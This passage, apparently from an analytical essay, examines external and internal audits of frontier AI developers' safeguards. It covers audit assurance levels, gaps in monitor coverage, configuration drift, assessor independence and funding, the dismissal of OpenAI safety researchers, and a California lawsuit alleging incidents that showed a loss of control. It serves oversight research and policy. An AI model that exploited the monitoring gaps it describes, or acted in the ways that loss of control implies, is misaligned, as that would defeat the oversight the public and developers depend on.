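| AAL-1, limited | Versions of one system through an interface, selected documents and key staff; weeks to a few months | The documents support the claim, and nothing glaring contradicts it | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to model internals, samples of logs, safety cases and interviews across departments; months | The monitor examined the expected share of activity in the areas sampled | $1 million or more |
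| AAL-3, high | All models and their internals, continuous monitoring and any relevant staff; several years | The claim holds across the company and continues to hold | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections; continuous | The claim holds even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor | Several million dollars a year |

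The difference between AAL-2 and AAL-3 matters for safeguards. Suppose a company runs 50 kinds of workload and its monitor is disconnected from one of them. An AAL-2 auditor who checks ten kinds at random has a 20% chance of checking the unmonitored one. An AAL-3 auditor who continuously compares everything the models produce with everything the monitor receives should find the gap, unless someone has tampered with the records.

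Brundage and colleagues also describe how an audit can be correct about what it examined but misleading about the company. In one such error, which they call portfolio blindness, the auditor examines the most visible system while a riskier one runs elsewhere. OpenAI's 99.9% coverage figure for coding agents could easily lead to this mistake, because it gave no information about hacking evaluations. Another error, configuration drift, occurs when the company changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit. They therefore recommend that an audit's conclusions expire automatically when their main assumptions stop being true.

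In January the paper recommended AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It counted an earlier METR review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's later work at Anthropic was closer to AAL-2 in length and access, though METR did not audit the company's safeguards. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which stand to gain from more assessment work, but the paper states plainly how little the lower levels can detect.

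In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that the discussion of auditing has started in the wrong place, because companies make few structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control. She wants the evidence itself to be public, since nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. Brundage and colleagues think transparency alone can't create enough trust, because companies have good reasons to keep many details secret and laypeople can't interpret them.

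The two positions are easier to reconcile for safeguards than for the risk of losing control of AI. Coverage is well defined, and an auditor can check it against logs. If a company published its coverage for each type of workload, the auditor would have a precise claim to verify.

Internal audit is a cheaper complement to external audit. An internal audit team works for the company but reports to its board instead of the managers whose work it examines. It can see trade secrets without a new contract and check every month that monitors are connected. But it normally publishes nothing, and its members depend on the company for their jobs. Brundage and colleagues cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning. After the crashes, critics faulted regulators for letting Boeing certify too much of its own work. Brundage and colleagues also conclude from aviation and nuclear power that people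 who report safety problems need structural independence and protection from retaliation. So an internal audit would be most useful to outsiders if an external auditor could read its findings and speak to the team privately.

### Who pays, and how many assessors are there?

An auditor who fears losing a client has a reason to accept its explanations. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when financial auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. They would require cooling-off periods between jobs at auditors and developers, and at AAL-3 someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

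METR avoids part of this problem. Donors fund it, and according to its *Featured Research* page, it accepts no compensation for this work, though companies have given it access to models and free use of them. It still depends on the companies for access, which is why it let them withdraw from the pilot quietly. An assessor paid by an independent fund would therefore also need a right of access. Otherwise, a developer could choose a less demanding assessor.

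The audits would cost frontier developers very little, but the shortage of qualified assessors is a more serious limit. METR lists at least six partnerships with developers between October 2025 and August 2026, four of which concerned Anthropic alone. It now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it made a systematic mistake, such as relying too heavily on AI agents to analyse records, that could affect what the public believes about both companies.

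Companies can reasonably worry about security at such small organisations. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information and has since spent more on security. These incidents are a good reason to make assessors work on a company's own devices, as OpenAI did, but they do not justify limiting which employees an assessor may question.

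### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October, OpenAI confirmed that the week before it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company accused them of a breach of trust and that they accused it of putting corporate interests before safety.

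Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that the reason for his dismissal was how he communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In their letter, the three dismissed researchers worried that their dismissals would discourage colleagues from raising concerns and working with outsiders.

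OpenAI gave a different account in a statement, which appears in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said it had never dismissed anyone for that. It also promised to go ahead with outside assessors.

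We can't tell from the public evidence who is right, because OpenAI has not described the breach and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI's November agreement with METR is some evidence against this, although the company acknowledged that the assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

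Whichever account is true, an engineer who isn't sure what she may tell an assessor, and has seen colleagues lose their jobs over sensitive information, will probably say less. OpenAI could make this less likely by publishing its rules on what staff may share and letting assessors interview staff privately. METR proposed private interviews the day before Anthropic announced its access.

David Robinson's resignation matters for a similar reason. He led the writing of OpenAI's launch reports, so he would know which figures the writers considered and left out. An assessor who wanted to ask him how those reports were written would now have to find him outside the company, where confidentiality duties might limit what he could say.

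### What an outsider needs to test each safeguard

The access an outsider needs to check a developer's report depends on the safeguard. An ordinary user of a public product can test some claims, but checking most claims about internal use requires the company's records, and fully testing a linear probe requires the model's activations.

| Safeguard | With a public product | With company records and interviews | With model internals |
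|---|---|---|---|
| Output monitoring | Whether the product blocks harmful requests | Coverage, alerts, response times and results of synthetic attacks | Seldom needed, though testers may need the raw chain of thought |
| Human-in-the-loop requirement | Whether the product asks users for approval, and whether they can switch this off | How often staff review actions, for how long, and how many planted errors they catch | Not needed |
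| Linear probe | Only the combined effect of the probe and other protections | Threshold, test results and date of recalibration | Recall and false alarms on new examples |

Access to a more powerful model therefore does little to help outsiders judge human oversight. A tester could spend months with an unreleased model without learning that reviewers have 20 seconds for each change, which someone could find out in a day by reading the review logs and talking to three of the reviewers for an hour. OpenAI's approved contact lists are a bigger obstacle to judging human oversight than to a technical test of a monitor.

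An assessor can read every document about a probe and still not know how it handles unfamiliar attacks. The developer could run the assessor's own examples and return the scores, but the assessor would still need a way to confirm that the probe and threshold are the ones in use. Brundage and colleagues propose similar checks at AAL-2 to confirm that an audited model matches the deployed one.

For output monitoring, access to the servers' records would let an assessor calculate coverage independently instead of relying on the company's own figure.

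### Does the law already deter false reports?

There is a reasonable case that the threat of legal action keeps developers honest, which would make outside checks less important. A false statement can break California's law and, as Charnock and colleagues argue, leaves a record that regulators can use. The threat is real, since ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A large company's lawyers are therefore likely to check its safety claims carefully before publication.

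But the expected fine is small. If a false statement had a 1 in 10 chance of exposure, California's maximum penalty of $1 million would mean an expected fine of $100,000, a third of the lowest estimate for an AAL-1 audit. The damage to the company's reputation could be far greater, but it also depends on someone discovering the falsehood, which is difficult when only the company holds the logs.

The law also does little about errors the company hasn't noticed, because the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. OpenAI, for example, may have believed its 99.9% figure.

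Legal risk may even make reports less informative, because a cautious lawyer may prefer a vague assurance to a precise figure. It probably makes outright lies about safeguards rare, but most of the gaps exposed in 2026 came from omissions and from mistakes that the companies had not found. An assessor with access to the logs can catch both without proving that anyone lied.
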